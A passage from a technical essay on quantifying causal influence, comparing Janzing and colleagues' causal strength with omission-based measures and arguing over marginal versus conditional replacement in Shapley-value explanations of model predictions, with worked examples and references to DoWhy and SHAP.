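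P0 excludes two measures of causal influence in the warning light example. If half of the bits arrive wrong, the example becomes the earlier one with two coins. The average causal effect of X on Y is the difference between P(Y = 1|do(X = 1)) and P(Y = 1|do(X = 0)). The light is on half of the time whether X is set to 1 or 0, so the effect is zero. But the light still depends on X once Z is known, so the data don't fit a graph in which only Z influences the light, and the measure violates P0. The share of Y's variance that X explains is also zero, so it violates P0 for the same reason.

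Mutual information, I(X;Y), is also zero here, so it violates P0. It also violates P3, because I(X;Y|Z) is one bit. Janzing and colleagues instead reject it because a common cause can make X and Y dependent even if there is no arrow between them.

They also reject Ay and Polani's information flow, although it uses interventions. One version measures how much Y depends on X when someone sets X, which is zero for the light. Another version also sets Z. If Z influences X and one bit in ten is transmitted incorrectly, this version gives 0.47 bits. It would give one bit if X influenced Z and the joint distribution were the same. The light's mechanism and the distribution of its inputs are identical in the two cases, so the difference violates P2.

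Conditional mutual information is the measure most relevant to the dispute over omission, and it satisfies all five postulates as Janzing and colleagues word them. It meets P3 with equality. If Y has no other causes, there is nothing to condition on, so it reduces to I(X;Y), as P1 requires. It uses only the quantities that P2 allows. When it is zero, Y is independent of X given the other causes, so the data fit the graph without the arrow. If several causes together provide no information about Y given the rest, none of them does individually, as P4 requires.

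Janzing and colleagues use a limiting case to argue against I(X;Y|Z) as a measure of X's influence on Y. Suppose X is an exact copy of Z and strongly influences Y, while Z's direct influence on Y becomes weaker and weaker. As long as any of that direct influence remains, Z is a direct cause of Y, and I(X;Y|Z) is zero. Once it has gone, X is the only direct cause of Y, and P1 and P2 require the measure to equal I(X;Y).

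A simple example shows the jump. Let Z be a coin toss and X its copy, and let Y copy X with probability 1 − w and Z with probability w. Conditional mutual information is one bit when w = 0 and zero for every positive w, so even an arrow from Z to Y that acts once in a million times reduces the score of X from one bit to zero. Causal strength is 1 − log₂(1 + w), which falls smoothly from one bit at w = 0 to 0.99 bits at w = 0.01 and zero at w = 1, where Y no longer uses X.

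So a defender of omission can accept all five postulates and reject only an unstated sixth, that a small change in the mechanism should produce only a small change in strength. The alternative is to condition on Z whether or not it directly causes Y. This removes the jump and suits a forecaster, who will use any information available. But it violates P1 and P2, because the strength of X→Y then depends on how closely X follows a variable that doesn't directly influence Y. Transfer entropy has this fault in the copying series, where it conditions on an earlier value of Y.

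The unwritten requirement seems reasonable for the purpose Janzing and colleagues had in mind. They wanted to separate weak arrows from strong ones, so that people who draw causal graphs can decide which arrows to leave out. A measure is not much use for this if adding one negligible arrow can reduce a strong arrow's score to zero. They also write that not every reasonable measure has to satisfy their postulates, that their list may be incomplete, and that the right way to quantify an influence may depend heavily on what the measure is for.

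*Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (2014) uses P3 without the other postulates to derive lower limits on the strength of an arrow from the entropies of observed variables, even when hidden common causes link those variables in pairs. The limits hold for any measure that satisfies P3. Under the same postulate, the increase in loss from omitting X from a set that contains all of Y's direct causes is a lower limit on X's influence. Both sides of the dispute can therefore treat a large increase as evidence of strong influence, but a small increase leaves open how strong the influence is.

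### Rare causes and cancelling paths

Causal strength can also be small when a cause has a large effect. The sum in P_cut(y|z) includes the term for x′ = x, which is P(y|x,z) P(x), so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/P(x). Causal strength therefore cannot exceed H(X), the entropy of the cause.

Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, use a lottery to show why this limit matters. Winning has an enormous effect on what a person spends each month, so the average causal effect, which compares winners with everyone else, is large. But if the chance of winning is one in ten million, H(X) is about 0.0000025 bits, and the lottery cannot score higher than that on any measure limited by H(X). Schamberg and colleagues explain that the effect of winning and the effect of the lottery are different questions. Likewise, if everybody took the vaccine, its causal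 strength would be zero however well it worked, because redistributing the doses would change nothing.

Janzing and colleagues considered an alternative, channel capacity, which does not depend on the actual distribution of X. It is the largest mutual information between X and Y that any distribution of X could produce through the same mechanism. They describe channel capacity as measuring potential influence and mutual information as measuring factual influence. They preferred mutual information because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from limited data, and because it shows how much commonly observed changes in X influence Y. An audit that randomises features may therefore give a low score to a feature with a large but rare effect.

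Schamberg and colleagues also object to P4. In their example, a contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly, but lowers it indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, any sensible measure of the pill's total effect on the risk would be zero. But P4 does not allow a set of arrows to have zero strength when one of them has positive strength. Schamberg and colleagues accept that the two groups may be trying to measure different things, and that seems the best way to read the disagreement. Causal strength can be used to measure one or more arrows, but not the total effect of one variable on another.

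Their remaining complaint is that causal strength does not answer a clear causal question. It does answer a question, though one that a doctor or patient is unlikely to ask. In the vaccine example, it measures how much worse someone would predict infections, given people's ages, by assuming that doses were assigned at random when people had in fact chosen for themselves.

### Estimating causal strength by shuffling a column

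The definition requires the probabilities P(y|x,z), which are hard to estimate when the variables are continuous. Janzing and colleagues suggest working with a structural equation instead, Y = f(X,Z,E), where E is noise that stands for everything else that affects Y. The procedure starts from a table with one row per case and has five steps:

1. Learn f from the data and work out the value of E for each row. If the noise is simply added on, E is the difference between Y and the prediction.
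2. Shuffle a copy of the X column, which gives each row a random x′ and breaks the link with Z.
3. Calculate a new Y for each row from x′ and the row's own Z and E.
4. Put the new Y next to the original X and Z, and discard x′ and E. The rows now follow P_cut.
5. Estimate the relative entropy between the original rows and the new ones, using one half of the data for each so that the samples do not overlap.

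Breiman's shuffling technique also uses step 2, but it scores the model's new output against the real Y, so it needs neither the noise nor a relative entropy. In the numbered procedure, the new values of Y simulate what would happen after the cut, and the estimate is accurate only if f is.

Janzing and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated linear graphs with randomly chosen coefficients, in 100 runs with 1,000 cases each. They saw no significant loss of accuracy when they moved from three variables to a larger graph. In the simplest graph, with one arrow, some coefficient values produced a significant bias, which they thought would be difficult to correct.

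DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference, includes a version of this method under the name arrow_strength. The guide, DoWhy's *Direct Effect*, demonstrates it on 1,000 simulated cases from these equations, in which Z and all the noise terms have a variance of 1:

X = 2Z + noise,  Y = 3X + 4Z + noise

The function returns 41.3 for the arrow from X to Y and 14.7 for the arrow from Z to Y. By default, it reports a difference in variance for a continuous target and uses relative entropy only for categories, so these values are not in bits. According to the guide, removing the arrow from X increases the variance of Y by about 41.3. The increase is in the variance of Y given its direct causes, which is consistent with DoWhy's reference pages, where the measure is a distance between conditional distributions. This variance rises by 45, from 1 to 46, when X becomes random, and the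 estimate is 41.3 because the sample is finite. The total variance of Y would instead fall from 110 to 62, because the contributions of X and Z would no longer reinforce each other.

The same equations allow an exact comparison with omission:

| | X→Y | Z→Y |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in squared error from omission | 9 | 3.2 |
| Increase from randomisation, outputs averaged | 45 | 16 |
| DoWhy's estimate | 41.3 | 14.7 |
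| Conditional mutual information, bits | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Causal strength, bits | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Omission makes both squared-error scores five times smaller, because only a fifth of the variance of X remains once Z is known, and likewise for Z once X is known. In a linear model with two features, these fractions are always equal, so omission misstates the size of the influences but preserves their order. With three or more features, the fractions can differ, which can change the order.

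Users of the function can replace the default with another measure of difference, and the guide advises them to choose a unit that means something for their data. With the change in the mean as the measure, the same two arrows score 0.12 and 0.08, because cutting an arrow leaves the mean of Y at about zero. The default measure gives an arrow a score of zero if X is independent of the other causes and affects only the spread of Y, because cutting the arrow then leaves the average conditional variance unchanged. Relative entropy would be positive in that case. Someone who reports the default figure is therefore using the cut that Janzing and colleagues proposed, but with a measure that does not satisfy P0.

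### Why strength is not a contribution

Causal strengths are not additive, as the example with three series showed, so they are not shares of Y's variation. The strength of a single arrow can even exceed the entropy of Y. If one bit in ten arrives wrong, the entropy of the warning light is 0.47 bits, but the arrows from X and Z each have a strength of one bit.

In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024) propose a separate measure for dividing up the variation. They write each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, then substitute these functions into one another to express the target using only the noise terms. A variable's intrinsic contribution is the part of the target's uncertainty that comes from the variable's own noise, excluding whatever the variable inherited from its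 causes.

DoWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence* explains the idea with three trains. Train C waits for train B, which waits for train A. In the simulated data, each train adds a delay of its own, drawn as the absolute value of a normal variable with a standard deviation of 5 for A and 1 for B and C. Cutting the arrow from B to C would make a large difference to C, because C inherits all of B's delay. Measured in variance, the arrow's strength is about 9.4. But B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only about 0.4, against 9.1 for A, so removing the delay that B itself adds would hardly help.

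In symbols, let N_j be the noise term of variable j, and let T be a set of other noise terms that are already known. The contribution of variable j is

ψ(Y|N_T) − ψ(Y|N_T, N_j),

where ψ is a measure of uncertainty such as variance or entropy. The result depends on which terms are already in T, so Janzing and Blöbaum's group average over all orders with Shapley values. *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) points out that the contributions then add up to the whole uncertainty of the target, provided that the target's own noise gets a share.

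For the warning light, the noise term of X is the transmission error, and the light is on exactly when one occurs. X therefore contributes all 0.47 bits and Z none. If every bit arrives correctly, the light never varies and every contribution is zero, but the causal strength of both arrows is still one bit.

The intrinsic contribution is the extra uncertainty from not knowing N_j, so its formula has the same form as the increase in uncertainty from omitting a feature. This is consistent with the 2013 argument because the noise terms are independent of each other and, by Theorem 4, omission and causal strength give the same value for independent causes. Janzing and Blöbaum's group therefore avoid the problem with omission by applying it to variables that cannot substitute for one another.

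They also explain why the result is causal. They consider what they call structure-preserving interventions, which randomise each variable in a way that imitates its usual dependence on its causes and so leave the joint distribution unchanged. Cutting an arrow changes that distribution, and causal strength measures the change.

Measuring intrinsic contributions requires more knowledge than measuring causal strength, because an analyst needs a structural equation for every variable upstream of the target as well as the target itself, and has to recover the noise. *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* develops an alternative that divides the target's variance among observed variables in a fixed order. It presents this as answering a different question, and notes that attributions can change with the level of detail in the causal graph. In the train example, if the graph included a signal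 fault that causes most of train A's delays, most of A's contribution would move to the fault. The strength of the arrow from B to C would stay the same, because P2 makes it independent of anything further upstream.

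## Does the argument hold for the inputs of a trained model?

Causal strength describes an arrow in a causal graph, and the mechanism behind that arrow is often a natural process that nobody can run at will. A trained model is easier to study because anyone can give it any combination of inputs and read the output. In their 2019 paper, Janzing and colleagues discuss explanations of individual predictions, such as why a bank's model gave one applicant a low credit score. Many of these explanations use Shapley values, which are calculated by repeatedly treating some features as unknown. The paper is about which values to substitute for those features.

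### Shapley values and the value function

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. When analysts apply it to a prediction, the features take the place of the players. Start with every feature unknown, reveal them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output. Then do the same for every possible order and average the changes. The Shapley value of feature i is

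φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. The value function v(S) is the expected output when one knows only the features in S.

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, explain why changing one feature at a time is not enough. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 for people who are both old and well paid, and 0 for everyone else. For someone young and badly paid, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both makes it 1. In a dataset of personal attributes and incomes, they found that no single feature had any influence on the classification for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined.

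Suppose half of all people are old and half are well paid, independently of each other. For someone who is both, v is 1/4 with nothing known, 1/2 with either feature known and 1 with both known. The feature that comes first therefore adds 1/4, and the one that comes second adds 1/2. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 3/8. The two values sum to 3/4, the difference between this person's output and the average output. Shapley values always sum to that difference for the value functions in this dispute.

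According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for Shapley values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed using these values to explain predictions in 2010. The method became popular after Lundberg and Lee presented a version called SHAP, along with free software, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They list three properties an explanation should have: the scores add up correctly, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They argue that only Shapley values have all three.

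But this uniqueness result takes the value function as given and provides no basis for choosing one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that analysts use many different value functions, and that these produce very different scores for the same prediction.

### A definition and its approximation

Most models can't accept an input with some entries missing, so a value function needs a rule for filling the gaps. Let x be the case to explain, and let R stand for the remaining features, those outside S. Lundberg and Lee define the value function by conditional replacement:

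v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the average output among cases that share the known values. For an optimal model, conditional replacement gives the same result as a perfect refit, so the definition amounts to omitting every feature in R.

The conditional average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee suggest assuming that the features are independent. The formula then becomes

v(S) ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

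where X_R comes from its overall distribution. This is marginal replacement. If the model is also linear, one can skip the averaging and simply plug in the mean of each unknown feature.

The theory behind SHAP therefore justified a different quantity from the one that much of the software computed. Some statisticians tried to fix this by estimating the conditional average more accurately, as in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper to discourage this. They argue that what the software computed, supposedly as an approximation, is the right definition, and that moving it closer to the conditional average makes the explanations worse.

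### Only the inputs cause the output

Janzing and colleagues begin by distinguishing a true feature of an object from the number that someone feeds into the algorithm to represent it, though the two usually have the same value. For example, a thermometer's reading is a true feature, but a model's forecast depends on the number in its input field. That number is normally copied from the reading, but anyone can type in a different one.

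The algorithm computes the output Y from the inputs, so they are its only direct causes. The true features may be causally related in a different way. For example, a disease may cause the symptoms from which a model predicts it, but the symptoms recorded in the input still cause the model's output. Janzing and colleagues rely only on the fact that the inputs determine the output, so they can leave open how the true features influence one another.

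Janzing and colleagues use the backdoor criterion, a rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to find the average output when someone sets the inputs in a set T to the values x_T and leaves the remaining inputs, R, alone. A backdoor path is a route between a cause and its effect that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. In the thermometer example, one such path runs from the first input back to the first thermometer's reading, then to the air temperature, the second reading, the second input and the output. Paths like this make observation misleading because they allow X_T and Y to vary together even where X_T has no influence.

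Under the criterion, one can correct for this with any set of variables that blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that X_T influences. The remaining inputs meet both conditions. A backdoor path can reach the output only through one of them, and typing a number into one field doesn't change the number in another. The correction consists of averaging over R with its ordinary distribution:

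E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = Σ E[Y | x_T, x_R] P(x_R) = Σ f(x_T, x_R) P(x_R) = E[ f(x_T, X_R) ]

The sums run over x_R. The first equality is the backdoor adjustment, and the second holds because Y is the output of f. The result is marginal replacement, because the weights are P(x_R) rather than P(x_R | x_T). The intervention therefore breaks the dependence between the inputs in T and those in R but preserves the dependence among the inputs in R.

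The derivation proves that marginal replacement measures the effect of setting the inputs, but not that an explanation ought to measure this. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects to methods that treat features as independent, because in the real world changing one feature may change another. For example, a loan model might use only an applicant's savings. Typing a higher salary into the form has no effect on the score, so marginal replacement gives salary zero. But an applicant who gets a higher salary will probably save more, and the score will rise. Janzing and colleagues' distinction shows that salary can have no effect as an input and still have an effect as a true feature. An auditor who wants to know what the model uses needs the effect of the input. An applicant who wants advice needs the effect of the true feature, which requires a causal graph of the applicant's finances.

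### An unused feature that gets credit

To show what goes wrong with conditional replacement, Janzing and colleagues use two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f(x₁,x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. These are the value functions for a case in which both features are 1:

| Known features | v, conditional replacement | v, marginal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
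| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when x₂ is the only known feature. Conditional replacement then fills in x₁ from cases where x₂ = 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of those cases. Marginal replacement fills in x₁ with a coin toss.

Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ the following Shapley values:

- conditional: ½ (1 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1) = 1/4
- marginal: ½ (1/2 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

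The scores for x₁ are 1/4 and 1/2. Conditional replacement therefore splits the credit equally between a feature that determines the output and one the model never uses. For the forecast that repeats the first thermometer, a reading of 20 degrees puts the output 5 degrees above average, and conditional replacement credits 2.5 degrees to each thermometer.

A standard property of Shapley values is that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction by noting that this property applies to the value function v, not to the model f. Under conditional replacement, learning x₂ changes v, so x₂ contributes to the game that v defines. Analysts who cite the property as a guarantee about f are relying on a claim that nobody has proved.

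Sundararajan and Najmi had already made this point with an example. Their model squares one feature, y, and ignores another, x. In nearly all cases x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but very rarely both are 5. The output is then 25, about 22.5 above average. Because x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, conditional replacement assigns about 11.25 to each feature.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tested conditional replacement on data from 442 diabetes patients. They fitted a linear model that used only three of the ten available features, and the seven unused ones still received nonzero scores. These scores reflect both the dependence between features and a shortage of matching patients. The conditional averages came from patients who exactly matched the case on the known features, and few patients match exactly on a continuous measurement. If every value in a case is unique, any one feature identifies the patient,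 and all ten features get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi point out this flaw and show that the scores change when patients with similar values count as matches. The examples with two features are stronger evidence because they isolate the effect of dependence, and they are enough to establish the point.

### Why omission errs in both directions

Omission understates an influence in the copying series and the vaccine example. With two identical features, it instead attributes influence to a feature that has none, because Shapley values compare more sets of features.

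Omission in the earlier sense compares predicting from all the features with predicting from all but one. It gives zero for x₁, as it did for the first thermometer. It also gives zero for x₂, which is correct. If a variable has no arrow to Y, omitting it while keeping all of Y's direct causes never makes an optimal prediction worse. The comparison can therefore miss a feature's influence, but it never gives a nonzero value for a feature that has none.

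Shapley values also include the comparison between knowing nothing and knowing x₂ alone. Knowing x₂ raises v from 1/2 to 1 because x₂ reveals x₁, which determines the output, so x₂ gets credit for the effect of x₁.

Both errors come from treating one feature as a substitute for another. A feature adds nothing if its duplicate is already known, but gets credit for the duplicate's influence as well as its own if the duplicate is still unknown. In the example, x₁ loses 1/4 and x₂ gains 1/4. The gains and losses must balance because both methods divide the same total, f(x) − E[f(X)], which is 1/2 here. The theorem that omission never exceeds causal strength therefore doesn't carry over to Shapley values, which can be too high or too low.

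### Earlier forms of the argument

Janzing and colleagues give much of the credit to a 2016 paper by Datta and colleagues, which they write "contains all the ideas of this work at least implicitly". Datta and colleagues wanted to help auditors detect discrimination. They imagine a moving company that uses a model to choose whom to hire. The model's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. 20% of women get an offer. When an analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, the number of offers doesn't change. When the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, women's hiring rises by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the decisions about women more than gender does. The difference could matter in court, because under US law a company may be able to defend a requirement that the job makes necessary.

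Their general definition measures an input's influence on Q, which can be any property of the model's behaviour, such as the share of women who get an offer. The influence is the value of Q on the real data minus its value when independent random draws from the input's own distribution replace that input. They extend this to sets of inputs and use Shapley values to combine the results. Their paper appeared before SHAP, so they could not address Lundberg and Lee's definition.

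Sundararajan and Najmi also had the formula that Janzing and colleagues recommend, and called it Random Baseline Shapley. The method picks another case at random and uses its values for all the unknown features. They showed that it never credits an unused feature, but they argued from a list of desirable properties rather than from causal reasoning.

However, they misdescribe Datta and colleagues' method as drawing every feature separately. Datta and colleagues define the replacement values for a set of inputs as a draw from the set's joint distribution, and Janzing and colleagues do the same. The objection would be fair if the features were drawn separately, because that would also break the links among the replaced features. For example, if a model multiplies two binary features that are always equal, separate draws would give an average output of 1/4 when the real average is 1/2.

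Another of Sundararajan and Najmi's criticisms does apply to marginal replacement. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. When both are 2, the first feature gets a Shapley value of 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the score is meant to explain why the output differs from its average, and an unusual value explains more of that difference than a common one. The reply is convincing for that purpose. It also means that the scores depend on the comparison group as well as on the model and the case.

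### Experiments with a disputed ground truth

Janzing and colleagues also compare the two methods numerically. They use linear models, f(x) = a₀ + Σ aⱼxⱼ, and take the true contribution of feature j to be aⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), the feature's coefficient times its value's distance from the mean. A method's error is the difference between the Shapley value it gives and this true contribution.

The first experiments use simulated Gaussian data with three and then ten features. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues chose new random coefficients, new correlations and a new case to explain. They set one coefficient to zero in the smaller setting and three in the larger, so that some features were unused. Gaussian data have an exact formula for the conditional distribution, so they could draw conditional replacements directly.

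The other experiment uses smartphone measurements of people's movements, with 561 features and 10,299 samples. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three, and computed marginal Shapley values with SHAP and conditional ones with shapr. They needed to be able to read the model's coefficients, but it didn't matter whether the model predicted well. The conditional distribution is unknown, so shapr estimated it by giving more weight to samples that resembled the case being explained.

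Janzing and colleagues present the errors as histograms and conclude that marginal replacement is the better choice. On the simulated data, marginal replacement was most precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

The trouble is that marginal replacement can't lose this contest. In a linear model, revealing feature j replaces its mean with its actual value, whatever else is known, so

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = aⱼxⱼ − aⱼE[Xⱼ] for every set S.

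The marginal Shapley value therefore equals what Janzing and colleagues call the truth. Any error comes from estimating the means with a finite sample, and there is no error if the coefficient is zero. Lundberg and Lee had derived the same formula, but only by assuming that the features are independent, which is the assumption in dispute.

Conditional replacement misses this target whenever the features are dependent. For example, if f = x₁ and the two features are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the expected output given only x₂ is 0.8x₂, so the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is 0.4x₂. When x₂ is 2, this value is 0.8, which Janzing and colleagues would count entirely as error because the model does not use x₂. A defender of conditional replacement would not call it an error, because x₂ helps to predict the output.

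The experiments show that the two methods disagree on real data as well as in constructed examples, but they can't show which method is right, because the choice of ground truth already determines the answer. The case for marginal replacement rests on the causal derivation and on the example of the unused feature.

### What SHAP computes now

In a footnote to the November 2019 version of their paper, Janzing and colleagues report that SHAP's developers had already changed its method for tree-based models in response to their argument. In that version's abstract, they write that parts of SHAP are unaffected because those parts compute marginal averages anyway. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, they drop this statement and write that their conclusion contradicts the view of SHAP's developers. Both versions make the same recommendation.

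By then Lundberg and Lee were moving towards it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, adopt the interventional value function with a "flat causal graph", in which no input influences another. This matches how Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs. But Lundberg and Lee did not reject conditional replacement altogether. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which they wrote with two colleagues, argues that the choice depends on the application.

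SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* gives E[f(x) | do(X_S = x_S)] as the usual value function, and the conditional version as an alternative. The current documentation describes several options:

| Type of explanation | What stands in for unknown features | Kind of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, Kernel method | Values from a background dataset | Marginal |
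| Linear model, Independent or Partition option | Values from a background dataset | Marginal |
| Linear model, Impute option | Values that respect the correlations | Conditional |
| Tree model, with background data | Values from the background dataset | Marginal |
| Tree model, without background data | Averages weighted by training counts in the tree | Neither |

For tree models, SHAP's documentation cites the 2020 paper as the source of its rules for dependent features, although the same passage still starts from the premise that "SHAP values rely on conditional expectations". For linear models, it gives the interventional score as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the formula used as the ground truth in the experiments.

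The causal argument only partly explains the spread of marginal replacement. *shapr*, which favours conditional values, attributes the method's continued use to much simpler computation and easily available software.

Without background data (the last row of the table), the tree method follows the branches that match the known features. Where a branch depends on an unknown feature, it averages over both sides, weighted by how many training examples went each way. A feature that appears in no tree still scores zero. But the result is not marginal replacement, because the counts at each branch depend on the branches above it, which may involve known features. Since version 0.47, this has been the default when the user supplies no background data. Two analysts can therefore get different scores from the same function and model if only one of them supplies a dataset.

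## Which random values should be used, and for how many features at once?

An analyst who randomises a feature still has to choose which distribution the random values come from and whether to replace features one at a time or several together. Either choice can change a score from near zero to one bit.

### The distribution of the replacements

Suppose a dial has eight positions, and an alarm sounds whenever the dial is at position 8. In practice it is there 1% of the time. The dial is the alarm's only cause, so its causal strength is the mutual information between the two, which equals h(q) if the dial spends a share q of the time at position 8. This depends heavily on how the dial moves:

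| Distribution of the dial | Share of time at position 8 | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 1% | 0.08 |
| Uniform over the eight positions | 12.5% | 0.54 |
| The one that maximises information | 50% | 1.00 |

In the terms Janzing and colleagues used in 2013, the top row is the dial's factual influence and the bottom row, the channel capacity, is its potential influence. The dial's setting gives little information about the alarm when people use the dial as they actually do, but someone who moved it differently could send a full bit through it.

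In the lower rows, the dial itself behaves differently. If we instead keep the real cases and draw only the replacements uniformly, the relative entropy is 0.22 bits. Of this, 0.08 bits come from breaking the link between dial and alarm, and 0.14 bits from making the alarm sound 12.5 times as often. Drawing replacements from the observed distribution avoids the second effect when there is only one cause, because the alarm then sounds as often as before. This seems a good reason to prefer such replacements for measuring factual influence.

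Some researchers prefer the uniform distribution. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a measure called effective information, which *Causal Geometry* (2020) describes as the mutual information between uniformly distributed interventions and their effects. Hoel argues that the result then depends only on the mechanism, not on how often each cause occurs. A light switch that controls a bulb scores 1 bit, and a dimmer with 256 settings scores 8 bits, even if nobody ever uses either.

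But a uniform distribution depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In one of Hoel's examples, a system has eight states. The first seven each lead to a random one of those seven, and the eighth always leads back to itself. Effective information is about 0.55 bits. If we treat the first seven as a single state, it rises to 1 bit, which Hoel calls causal emergence. The arithmetic is the same as for the dial. Grouping the states raises the eighth state's share of the interventions from 1/8 to 1/2, and giving it that share without grouping would also yield 1 bit. Hoel accepts something close to this, and compares the grouping to a code that makes fuller use of a channel's capacity. The score therefore depends on how we choose the interventions as well as on the mechanism. Continuous features have the same problem, since drawing income uniformly and drawing its logarithm uniformly give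 very different distributions of income.

Measures that don't use information theory also require this choice. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, compare a dozen measures and point out that applying them requires a distribution over the causes. One of these measures is the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without it. For position 8 and the alarm, this is 1 in every row of the table. Another is the covariance of cause and effect, which is 0.01, 0.11 and 0.25 in the same rows.

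Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* how much uniform draws can change the explanation of a trained model's prediction. They examined a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and asked why it gave one well-educated person a low score. Capital gains had a Shapley value of −0.03 when replacement values were drawn from the data, but −0.79 when they were drawn uniformly. With uniform draws, the other four features had values near zero. This person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data. A uniform draw almost never gives exactly zero, so the second explanation compared this person almost entirely with people who had capital gains, who are rare in the data.

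The uniform draws had revealed a real property of the model, its strong response to large capital gains, though Merrick and Taly call such comparisons irrelevant. When they compared with each person in the data separately and grouped the people by the resulting explanations, they found a group of 4.4% for whom capital gains accounted for −0.70. Averaging over everyone hides this effect because large gains are rare. An auditor who draws replacements from the data can still find such effects by looking at the spread of the scores as well as their average.

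### A single baseline value

Many explanation methods replace each unknown feature with a fixed baseline value, such as black for every pixel of an image, instead of a random one. Merrick and Taly prove that when random replacements are drawn without regard to the known features, the resulting Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values obtained by using each possible replacement case as a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline therefore gives one term of that average.

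Comparing an input with a fixed baseline measures the effect of switching from one particular value to another, as in a drug trial where patients go from no drug to a standard dose. Janzing and colleagues distinguish this from their aim in 2013, which was to treat all values of a cause in the same way. The baseline also determines which difference is explained in a prediction. With a baseline x′, it is f(x) − f(x′) instead of the difference between f(x) and the average output. A feature that already has its baseline value scores zero, however much the model relies on it, so black pixels always score zero when the baseline is a black image.

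Comparing with a narrower group can be useful if the group matches the question. Merrick and Taly studied a model that had rejected a loan application from someone with a high income. When the application was compared with all applications, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each received a score of 0.00. When it was compared with accepted applications only, the scores were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

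Averaging over many baselines can also make large effects cancel. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210. But it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single baseline case. The hour raised the prediction relative to some cases and lowered it relative to others.

### Drawing several replacements together or separately

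Even if we know each feature's distribution, replacing two features at once requires choosing whether to draw their values independently or as a pair. Suppose the warning light comes on when two bits, X and Z, differ. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every bit arrives correctly, so X = Z and the light is always off. If we cut both wires and feed each with its own coin toss, the bits differ and the light is on half of the time, so the two arrows together have a strength of 1 bit. If we instead draw both bits as a pair from the data, they are always equal, the light stays off, and the strength is zero.

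In 2013, Janzing and colleagues chose to draw the replacement values separately for each arrow. Ay and Krakauer had already defined a measure in *Geometric robustness theory and biological networks* (2007) that is identical for a single arrow but draws the replacements for several arrows jointly. Janzing and colleagues imagine each arrow as a wire cut by a different attacker, so joint draws would require the attackers to communicate.

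Their mathematical reasons are stronger. With joint draws, the two arrows into the light have zero strength as a set, although each alone has a strength of 1 bit, which violates postulate P4. Joint draws can also preserve a dependence that the cuts should have removed. Suppose Y copies a coin toss X, and Z copies Y. If we cut both arrows and feed the open ends a matching pair of values, Y and Z still agree, even though no arrows remain in the graph.

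Ay and Krakauer wanted to measure robustness instead. When biologists disable a gene and nothing changes, either the gene did nothing or other genes compensated for it, and only the second case is robustness. Ay and Krakauer therefore define robustness as an input's causal contribution minus the loss from omitting it. They assume that the network readjusts to make the best use of its remaining inputs, much as a model does when it is refitted.

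For a single input, this difference equals the second term in Theorem 4 of the 2013 paper. Janzing and colleagues treat that term as the amount by which omission underestimates an influence, while Ay and Krakauer treat it as the amount of influence that the other inputs can compensate for. On Ay and Krakauer's view, omission, randomisation and the gap between them are all informative.

### Do the two papers by Janzing's groups conflict?

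In their 2020 paper on Shapley values, Janzing and colleagues draw values for the unknown features jointly, the option that the 2013 paper rejects. They do so because their intervention sets only the known features, so the unknown ones keep their usual dependence on each other. In the 2013 paper, the intervention acts instead on the inputs that receive random values.

The results can differ a great deal. Here is the expected state of the warning light (1 for on, 0 for off) when X and Z are both 1:

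| Known bits | Joint draws | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 |
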